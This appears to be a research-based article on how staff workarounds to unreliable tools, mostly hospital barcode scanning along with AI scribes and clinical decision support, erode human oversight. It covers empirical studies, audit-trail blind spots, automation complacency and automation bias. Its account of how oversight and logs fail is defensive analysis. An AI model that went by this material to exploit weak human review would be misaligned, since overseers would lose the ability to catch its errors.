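# How staff workarounds to unreliable AI tools weaken human oversight

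## What counts as a workaround, and what is human oversight meant to catch?

Human oversight of an AI tool means that a person watches what the tool produces and steps in when something is wrong. Hospitals, councils, police forces and software companies rely on it when they adopt tools that draft notes, reports or code, and they usually keep a record that someone checked the output. A workaround is an informal departure from the intended procedure that staff use to get work done when the procedure or the tool gets in the way. With some workarounds, staff stop checking the output, but the record still shows that they did. The best documented examples come from hospital wards and predate today's AI tools.

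Many hospitals use barcodes when giving out medicines. The nurse scans the medicine's label and then the patient's wristband, and a computer raises an alert if either doesn't match the doctor's order. Suppose the patient is asleep with the wristband under the blankets, and the nurse has taped a copy of its barcode to the computer cart. The nurse scans the copy in the corridor and carries the medicine in. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, a study of five American hospitals, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) found copies like this on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and nurses' belt rings.

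The log of that event shows no error, because the copy carries the right code. The computer finds the right patient, medicine, dose and time, and files the entry without an alert. But the bedside scan is meant to confirm that the person about to swallow the tablets is the person the doctor ordered them for, and scanning a copy doesn't confirm that. If the nurse then walks to the wrong bed, the log will still list the right patient. Koppel and colleagues used logs from some of the hospitals to help identify cases where nurses skipped the scan altogether, but they learned of the copied wristbands by watching nurses at work, interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings.

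### What a workaround is

Two definitions of workarounds recur in the hospital literature. In a 2005 study of a teaching hospital, Kobayashi, Fussell and Xiao called them "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Koppel and colleagues defined them more broadly, as staff actions that depart from "explicit or implicit rules, assumptions, workflow regulations, or intentions of system designers". Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, joined the two in one sentence, which works for most purposes. The older definition explains why people use workarounds (something exceptional has come up and the work has to go on). The newer one gives a standard for identifying them, which covers what the designers took for granted as well as the written rules. Possibly no hospital had a rule against taping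 a barcode to a cart, but doing so still counts as a workaround because the designers assumed that a wristband would be on a wrist.

The word "temporary" is the weak part of the first definition, because many workarounds last for years. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some had become official good practice before their study began, in which case the study would have missed them.

Four other things resemble workarounds. One is a slip, which is an accident, as when a nurse means to follow the procedure but picks up the wrong packet. Somebody using a workaround acts deliberately, but may not know that they are breaking a rule. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that some nurses worked around policies they had never heard of. So the intention that matters in a workaround is to get the job done.

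Sabotage has the opposite aim, to do harm or make the system fail. Debono and colleagues excluded malicious violations from their review, and Koppel and colleagues judged that none of the workarounds they identified was malicious. The boundary is more contested outside medicine. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) reviewed 84 papers on information systems and found that researchers used the word differently. Some treat every workaround as a product of resistance to the system, with sabotage at the far end of the same scale. Others describe staff who are trying to make an unworkable rule workable. The hospital evidence fits the second description much better. A manager who sees a taped barcode as resistance will probably look for someone to blame before checking the wristbands for faults.

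Refusing to use a tool is different again, because it tends to be visible. A doctor who writes every note by hand leaves a gap in the tool's usage figures, and the deployer (the organisation that put the tool into use and is responsible for it) can ask why.

An authorised exception is a departure that the organisation foresaw and allowed, such as using a button to give a drug in an emergency without a scan. The same act can be an authorised exception or a workaround, depending on the circumstances. Blijleven and colleagues mention staff who switch a record system into emergency mode when there is no emergency, because that mode skips the security checks. The log records the switch but not the circumstances, so this workaround looks the same in the log as an authorised exception.

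Workarounds are not necessarily bad. A nurse who gives an urgent drug first and deals with the scanner afterwards may well have done the right thing. Koppel and colleagues thought a workaround could be beneficial, neutral or dangerous for the patient, but their study did not measure which kinds caused harm.

### The parts of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and they intervene when their professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Under this definition, the effectiveness of oversight depends on how much less likely and less severe harm becomes, so a signature has value only if it goes with a lower chance of harm.

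Deployers build oversight from several parts, each of which catches a different kind of problem. An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor then reviews and signs.

In the verification step, a person must compare the tool's output with the facts before the output takes effect. With an AI scribe, the doctor checks the draft against their memory of the conversation. This step is meant to catch errors in individual cases, such as a misheard dose or a symptom the patient never mentioned. It relies on the doctor having time to read the whole draft, still remembering the consultation, and being free to correct mistakes.

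Time is often the first of these to run short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers apiece, which left under 15 seconds per answer, including the time to consult the sample solution. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this frustrating and ineffective. This was a design workshop and did not measure how many errors people caught, but it illustrates how little time a full check can leave for each item.

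An override is a decision to go ahead despite an alert or without a required check. The system usually asks for a reason and stores it. Overrides catch cases where the alert or rule is wrong, and over time the reasons show the deployer what needs fixing. If users cite torn wristbands two hundred times a month, the hospital needs better wristbands. For this to work, users must know enough to tell a false alarm from a true one, find their real reason on the menu, and expect no penalty for giving it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule an AI system may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could explain their decision well.

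An attestation is a signed or clicked statement that the user has reviewed the output. Signing or clicking doesn't find errors, but it attaches a name to the note, in the hope that people read more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. It can also stop a draft that nobody has opened from entering the file. An attestation assumes that the review has already happened and that the person could have declined to sign. Clicking takes about a second whether the doctor read for five minutes or not at all. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that in high-stakes uses the operator justify the decision in their own words, which is at least harder to do without looking at the output.

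A second reader is meant to catch what the first one missed. The first reader may have stopped looking for other answers after seeing the machine's (automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking). A second reader helps only if they look for themselves, which takes a colleague's time and enough standing to disagree. Hospitals already require a second nurse to confirm some high-risk medicines, but Koppel and colleagues found nurses confirming without reviewing anything. This is a pro forma check, meaning one recorded as done although nobody examined the output. Adding people can even make each of them less attentive. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and noted a risk that responsibility would be spread between them until neither fully held it.

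The audit trail is the stored record of what the tool produced, who changed or approved it, and when. It is meant to catch problems that every earlier part of oversight missed. An analyst may spot a pattern that no single doctor would see, such as a scribe that keeps confusing two drug names, and after a patient comes to harm, an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The trail requires almost no work from the frontline operator, the person who uses the tool in daily work. But it is useful only if somebody reads it and each entry is accurate. The entry "Reviewed by Dr Smith, 14:32" is good evidence that somebody pressed a button in Dr Smith's account at that time, but it doesn't establish that Dr Smith checked the output.

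Oversight also needs a route for reporting faults. If an AI scribe drops the word "not" once a week, a doctor can correct each note for years without stopping the fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct single outputs as they appear from those who watch the system over many cases and can retrain or redesign it. The first group reaches the second through fault reports. To make one, the doctor has to recognise a recurring fault in what may look like a one-off, know whom to tell, find ten minutes, and believe that the report will lead to a fix. Debono and colleagues describe hospital nurses who, when something blocked their work, asked colleagues they were close to instead of the people best placed to repair it, partly to protect their reputation for competence. The people who could remove the fault then don't learn about it.

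### What a person needs in order to oversee anything

Each of these parts assumes something about the user. Sterz and colleagues make such assumptions explicit, arguing that oversight reduces risk only if the person doing it meets all four of the following conditions. The person needs causal power, which means that some action open to them would change the outcome. They also need epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would help. Self-control means that they are awake, attentive and able to carry out what they decide. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means that they want to reduce the risk.

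The list is useful because it separates failures that look the same from outside. A reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if the stop button does nothing, or if everyone in the workplace ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Too little time can undermine more than one of the conditions. With a few seconds per case, a person cannot learn enough to judge it, and in extreme cases cannot even press the button before the output takes effect.

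Authority also seems to affect how much people feel they know. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseers in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern feelings and do not show that people without a meaningful choice catch fewer errors, but they do suggest that a deployer cannot fix a lack of authority by asking for another signature. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which humans are held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

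Managers who discover a workaround are likely to doubt the fourth condition, the intentions. The nurse with the taped barcode gives them little reason to, because wanting to let a patient sleep is a decent motive. The problem was that the nurse had not been given a quick way to confirm who was in the bed.

Oversight is complicated by the fact that the overseer and the user are often the same person. The doctor who is supposed to catch the AI scribe's mistakes also wants the note finished before the next patient comes in. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. In this example, a busy schedule is enough to cause it, even if the doctor is acting in good faith.

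### Procedure, practice and what people say they do

Workarounds arise in the gap between what safety researchers call work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is how people, including those who write procedures, think the work should be done. Work-as-done is what frontline staff actually do, including details only they know. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that one can compare the two without insisting that either is right. This is useful because the procedure itself is sometimes unworkable. In a Dutch university hospital, Blijleven and colleagues found that one cause of workarounds was a missing menu option. A doctor wants to enter 3.75 mg of prednisone, but the system offers only 2.5 or 5, so the doctor cannot both follow the menu and record the intended dose. In other cases the system required information that neither the doctor nor the patient had.

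A deployer can ask staff about their practice, but the answers will be work-as-disclosed, which Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, describes as what people say or write about the work. This differs from the work itself because people may not know the details, may struggle to put them into words, or sometimes fear the consequences of disclosing them. A nurse whose manager asks whether wristbands get scanned at the bedside has good reasons to say yes even if they don't.

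Audit trails don't fully solve this problem. A machine writes them, but much of what it records is also disclosure by users, who have reputations to protect. Users choose the reason for an override from a menu, and an attestation is a statement about one's own conduct. Even the recorded time of an event can be wrong. Debono and colleagues list studies in which the chart showed a medicine as given when the patient had not yet had it.

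The deployer sees only the record of checking. Much of the time the record matches the checking that was done, which is why it is worth keeping. The two stop matching when the tool is unreliable and staff are short of time, which are the conditions that produce workarounds. The record can also mislead about who is being careful. A nurse who cannot scan a wristband and logs an override adds one to the ward's count of exceptions. A colleague who scans a copy of the wristband kept on the cart adds none, and so looks better on a compliance chart.

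AI drafts can make it even easier for the record to differ from the checking that was done. To get around the barcode system, someone had to print a copy of a barcode and tape it up, where an observer could find it. A doctor can approve an AI scribe's note without reading it and without any equipment. If the draft happens to be correct, the record shows the same unchanged note, name and time whether the doctor read it carefully or not at all.

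## What did nurses do when barcode scanning kept failing?

The taped barcode replaces one of the seven steps in the procedure Koppel and colleagues describe. The nurse scans a staff badge to open the system, collects the medicines from the supply area, and compares each label by eye with the electronic medication record, an on-screen list of what the doctor has ordered and what the patient has already had. The nurse then scans the barcode on the medicine, scans the patient's wristband, gives the medicine, and documents that the patient has taken it.

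Nurses check five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, time and route (such as by mouth or by injection). After an alert, the nurse either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert. Overriding is also the official procedure when a barcode won't scan, so the designers had allowed for some failures.

The check does catch mistakes. In the year from June 2006, four of the hospitals logged 23,828 mismatch alerts after which the nurse apparently changed the medicine or the patient. That is nearly four for every thousand times a nurse gave a medicine or identified a patient. An individual nurse rarely sees this benefit, since well over 99 in 100 scans lead to no correction, but a failed scan delays the nurse immediately.

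### Fifteen ways around the scanner

Koppel and colleagues did their fieldwork between 2003 and 2006 at a teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed nurses on their rounds, joined staff meetings, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists, managers and IT staff. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, engineers and others looked for ways the whole process could fail and found 202, of which 92 involved the barcode system. The researchers also used a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. No single method would have found everything, and the logs contributed least, listed as a source for only three of the fifteen types of workaround identified.

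In seven of the fifteen types of workaround, staff skip a step. In one, they do the steps in the wrong order, and in the other seven, they change a step or add one without authorisation.

The simplest omissions were giving a medicine without scanning it or without scanning the patient. Often the nurse had little choice, because the wristband was missing, soaked or chewed. Other omissions had less to do with faulty equipment. Some nurses stopped comparing the label with the record by eye because they expected the scanner to raise an alarm if anything was wrong. A more reliable scanner would probably make that habit more common. Some doctors had no log-in for the electronic record, or no training in it, so they didn't notice that a patient was still getting a drug they no longer needed. Nurses missed special instructions for a medicine because these were behind an icon that looked the same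 whether or not there were any. A nurse might also give the next dose without checking whether the doctor had changed the order.

In the remaining omission, a high-risk medicine doesn't get the required check by a second nurse. Hospitals can set the barcode system to require an entry confirming this check. A nurse with no free colleague nearby may override the requirement, or have a colleague confirm without looking at the medicine. Either way, only one person has checked what the patient receives, but the log records the override as an exception and the empty confirmation as a completed double check. A second reviewer could similarly sign off on an AI draft without reading it.

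Only one type involves doing the steps out of order. The nurse documents the medicine as given before the patient has taken it. The software encourages this by prompting for documentation right after the scan, when the nurse may still have to crush a tablet or set up an infusion. Some patients also take a long time to swallow, and the system may time out if the nurse waits too long to confirm. So the nurse confirms first, and the entry usually becomes true a few minutes later. But if the patient then refuses the tablet or vomits, the record shows a dose the patient never had, and a doctor who sees no effect could draw the wrong conclusion about the drug.

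Using copied wristbands was one of the unauthorised steps. Koppel and colleagues found copies on carts, doorjambs, medicine-dispensing machines and the scanners themselves. Some nurses wore several patients' codes around one sleeve, so they had to pick the right one each time they scanned.

Nurses took a similar shortcut with the medicines. Suppose the order is for 200 mg and the nurse has four 50 mg tablets, each in its own package. The nurse scans one package four times. This is faster than scanning all four, and it does no harm if the tablets are identical. But if one of the three unscanned packages contains a different strength, or a different drug that looks similar, the scan can't reveal it.

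Other nurses took all the tablets out of their packages first and stuck the barcodes on a sleeve or on the cart, so they could scan the whole set in one motion. If a patient couldn't take all the tablets, the leftovers stayed on the cart without labels, and more collected there as the nurse went from room to room. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* (2021) describes the first nurse observed using a new barcode system, who had a medicine with a smudged label. The nurse copied the label from the doctors' electronic ordering system and pasted it in, so the computer was comparing the order with a copy of itself.

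Partial doses caused a different problem. A syringe might hold 10 mg of morphine when the doctor had ordered 4 mg. After scanning the syringe and giving 4 mg, the nurse had to take extra steps to correct the 10 mg that the system had filled in, and some nurses left it unchanged. When the pharmacy sent only half a dose, some nurses scanned it twice to record a full one, intending to give the rest when it arrived. In both cases the barcode check may have correctly matched the drug to the patient, but the record showed a larger dose than the patient had received, which could mislead the next person caring for them.

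The three other unauthorised steps make it easier to mix up patients or miss a warning. Some nurses prepared and carried medicines for several patients at once. Some took the scanner into the room but left the cart in the corridor, so they couldn't see alerts on its screen. Others muted the alarms so that patients could sleep. They may have thought the alarms were little help anyway, because the scanners beeped for most functions and nurses could confuse the beep for a wrong scan with the beep for a good one.

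### Why fixing one fault was not enough

Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Twelve were organisational, eleven technical, three related to the task, two to the patient and three to the physical surroundings. Several would be hard to predict from reading the procedure. On some medicines, a sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Some batteries failed, so staff kept the machines charging all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner, and one hospital group eventually had to replace all of its batteries. Insulin is kept in a refrigerator, so a nurse had to carry the vial to the scanner, take it back, and then walk to the patient. In an isolation room, an uncovered scanner would pick up contamination, but a protective plastic bag could interfere with scanning.

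Few of these causes are linked to just one workaround. The researchers connected skipping the medicine scan with 19 of the 31 causes, and they connected one cause, a scanning procedure slower or harder than the alternatives, with 14 of the 15 workarounds. A hospital that buys better wristbands therefore removes one reason for carrying copies but leaves others, such as the cart that won't fit through the door. These links are the researchers' judgments. They didn't count how often each cause produced each workaround, and they say some links are looser than others.

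Most of the causes were also well known. Staff reported them frequently, committees discussed them, and the vendors knew of many. But according to Koppel and colleagues, no one at the hospitals was in a position to see all the causes together, because oversight of the system was scattered across many units and services.

### What the override logs recorded

The logs recorded nurses giving medicine 307,698 times at the four East Coast hospitals in December 2005. In 31,772 of these cases (10.3%), the nurse overrode the medicine check and left a reason the researchers could classify. The corresponding rate for the patient check was 4.2%.

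The reasons nurses gave for overriding the scanner mostly don't explain why scanning failed. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides, 24,620 (77%) were unspecified scanning failures, where the nurse reported that the barcode wouldn't scan but not whether the problem was the barcode, the scanner or something else. Another 5,062 overrides involved damaged or missing barcodes, so the pharmacy would at least know what to check. Equipment failures such as flat batteries accounted for 575.

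Nurses weren't necessarily careless when they filled in the log. When a packet doesn't scan, a nurse often can't tell whether the barcode is faint or the scanner is weak, and with other patients waiting has no reason to investigate. The patient overrides fit this explanation, because the most common reason given for them was a missing or unreadable wristband, a specific fault that a nurse can see at a glance. The log seems to have been informative only about faults that were visible at the bedside.

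Koppel and colleagues point out that the 10.3% is also not a rate of workarounds. Some of the overrides were what the procedure prescribed for a medicine with no barcode. In others, the nurse could have scanned but didn't. A nurse who worked around the system by scanning one package four times produced no override.

### What observers counted in Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues catalogued workarounds but didn't measure how common they were. A Dutch group counted them, using an observation form based on the American team's list. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) examined whether workarounds were associated with errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020)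 used the same observations to find out when workarounds were most likely.

The fieldwork ran from 2014 to 2016 in four hospitals, when only eight in the Netherlands had this kind of barcode system. Three pharmacy students followed nurses on their rounds after passing an exam in disguised observation, a technique in which the nurses know someone is watching but not exactly what the observer is writing down. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's procedures to identify workarounds. They watched 272 nurses give 5,793 medicines to 1,230 patients and saw at least one workaround for 3,633 of the medicines (62.7%).

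The abstract of the 2018 paper reports a rate of 66% but gives no count to explain the difference. The 62.7% figure is safer because the 2020 paper gives the count. The points below hold with either figure.

In 36% of the 3,633 cases, the workaround was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Another 28% involved the patient scan, typically because the patient wasn't wearing a wristband, and 11% involved the medicine scan, for example scanning ahead of time, scanning for several patients together or ignoring an alert. The usual workaround in the Dutch hospitals was to do without the scan, rather than anything as elaborate as the copies and bangles in the American study.

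In the 2018 study, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds are the number of cases with an error divided by the number without one, and "adjusted" means that the researchers allowed statistically for some other differences between the cases.

Nurses skipping the scan and then giving the wrong drug probably explains only a small part of the link between workarounds and errors. Of the errors the observers recorded, 78% were omissions, where the patient didn't get a medicine they should have had. Another 8% were drugs nobody had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. Bedside scanning works well for stopping a wrong drug but much less well for catching a missed one. A hectic shift could also easily cause both workarounds and forgotten doses, and an observational study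 can't fully rule that out. The student observers had been told to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. The study is good evidence that workarounds and errors occur in the same places, but weaker evidence that scanning properly would have prevented most of those errors.

### When workarounds were most common

The 2020 analysis shows the effect of work pressure. Nurses used a workaround in 94% of cases on the evening round (6 to 10 p.m.), compared with 54% on the early morning round. The adjusted odds ratio for the evening was 3.60 (2.11 to 6.14), well below the unadjusted 8.79, so part of the raw difference came from other things that vary with the time of day, probably including how many nurses were on duty. The afternoon round (2 to 6 p.m.) had a smaller increase, with an odds ratio of 1.60.

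Staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. They occurred in 85% of cases on wards with six or more patients per nurse and in 45% on wards with five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61, 2.90 to 10.83). The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used software from a different vendor. With only four hospitals, some of the apparent effect of staffing could come from other differences between them, even though the statistical model allowed for differences between wards and between nurses.

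The type of medicine mattered too, though less. Workarounds were somewhat more likely with medicines that patients don't swallow, such as inhalers, eye drops and infusions (odds ratio 1.28). Van der Veen and colleagues explain this with the example of a nurse who mixes powder from a vial into an infusion bag. The vial has a barcode, but the bag that goes to the patient may not. The odds were also higher for classes of drug that nurses on these wards seldom gave (1.49). Workarounds were more likely on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday than on Sunday, while the other days didn't clearly differ from Sunday. The researchers suggest that Sunday is quieter, but that doesn't explain why the odds were higher on Saturday as well as Monday.

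Nurses with more than two years in the job were about as likely to use a workaround as newer ones (odds ratio 1.03), so inexperience with the system did not explain the workarounds. The study also found no association between workarounds and the share of medicines that carried a barcode, and the researchers concluded that hospitals were already barcoding enough of them. That seems too strong, because the study compared hospitals where at least 99% of medicines had barcodes with hospitals below that level, which was also the split between the single teaching hospital and the three general ones. The confidence interval, 0.47 to 3.15, is also compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

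### Why the two rates don't compare

Comparing the Dutch 62.7% with the American 10.3% doesn't show what share of workarounds logs miss, because the two figures measure different things. The American figure counts overrides, some of which were legitimate, while the Dutch figure counts any departure from the ward's procedure, including many that would never trigger an override. The figures also come from different countries and different software, about a decade apart. The American one covers every recorded dose in a month, and the Dutch one covers the rounds that students attended.

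Part of the gap may exist because the Dutch nurses skipped more scans than the American ones. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, made up about 23% of everything the Dutch observers watched. The American system would normally have logged a medicine given without a scan as an override, so a similar log of the Dutch nurses' rounds might have shown the skipped scans.

Even so, some of the gap is probably real, because several of the Dutch workarounds would look like ordinary use in any log. A nurse who scans ahead of time, or scans for several patients together, still produces a series of valid scans. The strongest evidence comes from within the American study, where twelve of the fifteen types of workaround were found only because somebody watched, asked or sat in a meeting. Measuring how much a log misses on a given ward would take a study that matched log entries with an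 observer's notes, round by round. Until then, an override rate is hard to use even as a minimum, since it leaves out workarounds that produce valid scans and includes overrides that weren't workarounds.

### Whether the problem has gone away

Scanners and software have improved since 2005, so the early results may have come from problems with new technology. In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) studied a newer system on two wards of a 700-bed Norwegian hospital, which had introduced it between 2017 and 2019. A pharmacist and a pharmacy student watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients. The nurses scanned 71% of the medicines and 80% of the wristbands, against a usual target of 95%. The observers saw nurses depart from the scanning procedure at least once while giving medicines to 152 of the patients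 (71%).

The scanning rate was only 71% largely because labels were missing, rather than because nurses lacked discipline at the bedside. Only 688 of the 884 medicines had a barcode, and nurses scanned 625 of those, or 91%. Of the 259 medicines that went unscanned, 196 had no barcode to scan. Nurses in this hospital had to print labels and attach them when they stocked the carts, on top of their other work. They did this hours before the medicines were given, often on a different shift. Some saved expired labels for later use to avoid printing new ones. For 70 patients, at least one medicine had no label.

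Many of the other findings were similar to those of Koppel and colleagues. The laptop battery was low in 13% of the observations. The scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, so some nurses scanned the medicines in the corridor, left the cart there and never scanned the patient's wristband. On particularly busy days, nurses tended to stop using the scanner altogether. Yet scanning stopped 11 patients (5%) from getting a medicine that a nurse had put in the drawer by mistake, and the nurses who scanned regularly valued it for this.

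The true scanning rates were probably lower than the measured ones, because observers watched the nurses openly and some nurses said they were scanning for that reason. The hospital could not easily find out what happened on other days, because its system provided neither override logs nor scanning statistics. Mulac and colleagues cite a smaller British study, by Barakat and Franklin, that had better results with similar technology and a similar way of stocking the ward. Nurses in that study scanned 83% of the medicines and identified every patient by barcode.

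More recent reports suggest that the trouble continues. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a unit where every nurse was supposed to scan both the wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. In the first three months of 2024, its compliance figures were 58%, 33% and 50%. This is a single unit that managers had picked out because its figures were low, so it is weak evidence about hospitals in general, but it does show that a mature technology can still go largely unused in places.

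The physical causes of failed scans have hardly changed. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, liquid medicines dripped on their labels and made the barcodes illegible. Staff had to replace each child's wristband on admission because the hospital used more than one identification system, and the printers often didn't work. Colleagues borrowed the laptops for other jobs. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, also lists missing or unusable barcodes, too few devices and poor network connections among the obstacles.

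The workarounds have also changed little. Nurses in *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds* left the computer in the corridor and memorised which medicines to give. Some also memorised the patient's identity details. Others added paper to the old out-of-order workaround by working from a printout and signing the electronic record before or after the round.

Britain's National Health Service has extended barcode scanning to implants and other items under a programme called Scan4Safety. At one of its demonstration sites, the hardest problem was that clinicians didn't scan at the point of care, or scanned a product after using it, when an alert could no longer prevent anything. Managers responded with more training, but one person interviewed for *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* said that "after a few months it goes back to how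 it was". The study also identified a risk for patients with implants. Staff usually scan implants, but not always, and anyone who later searches the records to find out who received a particular device may assume that the list is complete.

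## How does an AI tool that fails now and then change how people check it?

When a barcode won't scan, the nurse finds out immediately and has to deal with it before carrying on. Many of the nurses' workarounds began with an obstacle like this. A wrong AI draft doesn't force anyone to stop. If an AI scribe lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last year, the note looks as tidy as a correct one, and the doctor can sign it just as fast.

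A doctor checks an AI-drafted note by reading it. Reading note after note with nothing wrong in it slows the doctor down, which creates pressure to skip the check. An AI tool can therefore get people out of the habit of checking by being right most of the time.

### Slow, noisy or silently wrong

Sometimes an AI tool is down or too slow, and staff work around it. This failure is the most like a dead scanner battery, because the user notices it straight away. A doctor may type the note by hand or open a chatbot on a private phone. Using AI tools at work that the organisation has not approved is known as shadow AI. Typing by hand takes longer, but it avoids the tool's errors.

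Other tools raise alerts, for instance by marking passages in a draft that may be wrong. If most of the marks are false alarms, users learn to dismiss them. Hospitals have this problem with pop-up warnings in electronic records. In Relias Media's *Improve Clinical Decision Support to Alleviate Frustration*, researchers and hospital leaders describe clinicians who routinely dismiss alerts and may ignore the useful ones too. *Humans and Automation* links false alarms to the common design mistake of setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is.

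When serious errors are rare, most warnings can be false even if the warning feature catches nearly all the errors. Suppose 10 drafts in 1,000 contain a serious error, and the feature marks 9 of them along with a tenth of the 990 good drafts. The user then sees 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. Dismissing any one warning is a reasonable bet, but a user who dismisses them all misses nine serious errors.

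When the tool makes mistakes without any visible sign, users may start approving its drafts unread. Warning software can fail this way too, because a missing warning looks the same as a case with no problem. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reports that researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital found four malfunctions in the hospital's decision-support alerts, the first by chance during a demonstration.

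Generative AI may make silent errors harder to spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that studies have found users mistaking a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency also makes people more likely to defer to AI, but found no study that had tested this directly.

A deployer who reduces one of these failures may increase another. Warnings that catch more silent errors usually produce more false alarms, and impatient users may go back to their phones if a model that makes fewer mistakes is also slower.

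### The green light that stayed on

Researchers were studying silent failures long before AI scribes existed, mostly in aviation. They call poor monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency", and AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, notes that it is worst when the system is highly reliable. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it is complacent. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which a doctor shows by reading a wrong dose, half remembering a different one and leaving the draft unchanged.

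In the classic experiment on complacency, run at the Catholic University of America, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*) gave 24 adults a flight simulation. Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel tank levels and watch four gauges that a computer was supposed to monitor, all at once. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted out of its normal range. Usually the computer lit a red warning and fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't, the fault went away after ten seconds.

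One group worked with a computer whose reliability stayed constant. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9. For a second group, the computer alternated between these two levels from block to block. After the fourth block, the second group was catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the first group was still missing nearly half of them or more. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching any faults. The first group then improved but still didn't catch up with the second.

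More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the steady group. People whose computer missed nearly half the faults monitored it about as badly as people whose computer missed one in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine early on if it always behaves the same way.

The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The difference between steady and changeable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, the difference disappeared and they detected failures very efficiently. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed later studies and similarly concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's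 attention.

An AI scribe that drops a word in one note out of twenty, week after week, resembles the steady computer in the experiment. Its error rate doesn't change, although the doctor can't predict which note will be wrong, and the doctor always has other work to do. The comparison is loose, because watching a pointer is not much like reading a clinical note and the experiment didn't test anything more reliable than 87.5%. Still, it suggests that occasional errors alone won't keep people alert.

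### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in experiments with clinicians and count how many people follow them. In an influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. A newer simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less easily swayed (odds ratio 0.09), though 20 people is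 a small sample for such a large effect.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others (adjusted difference 14.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

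According to the trial report, the errors induced automation bias even in trained doctors. Some of them probably deferred to bad advice, but the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how many. The comparison group got correct answers from ChatGPT, so a doctor who spotted all three errors and ignored the advice would still have had less help than a doctor in that group. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the trial suggests that a course alone isn't enough.

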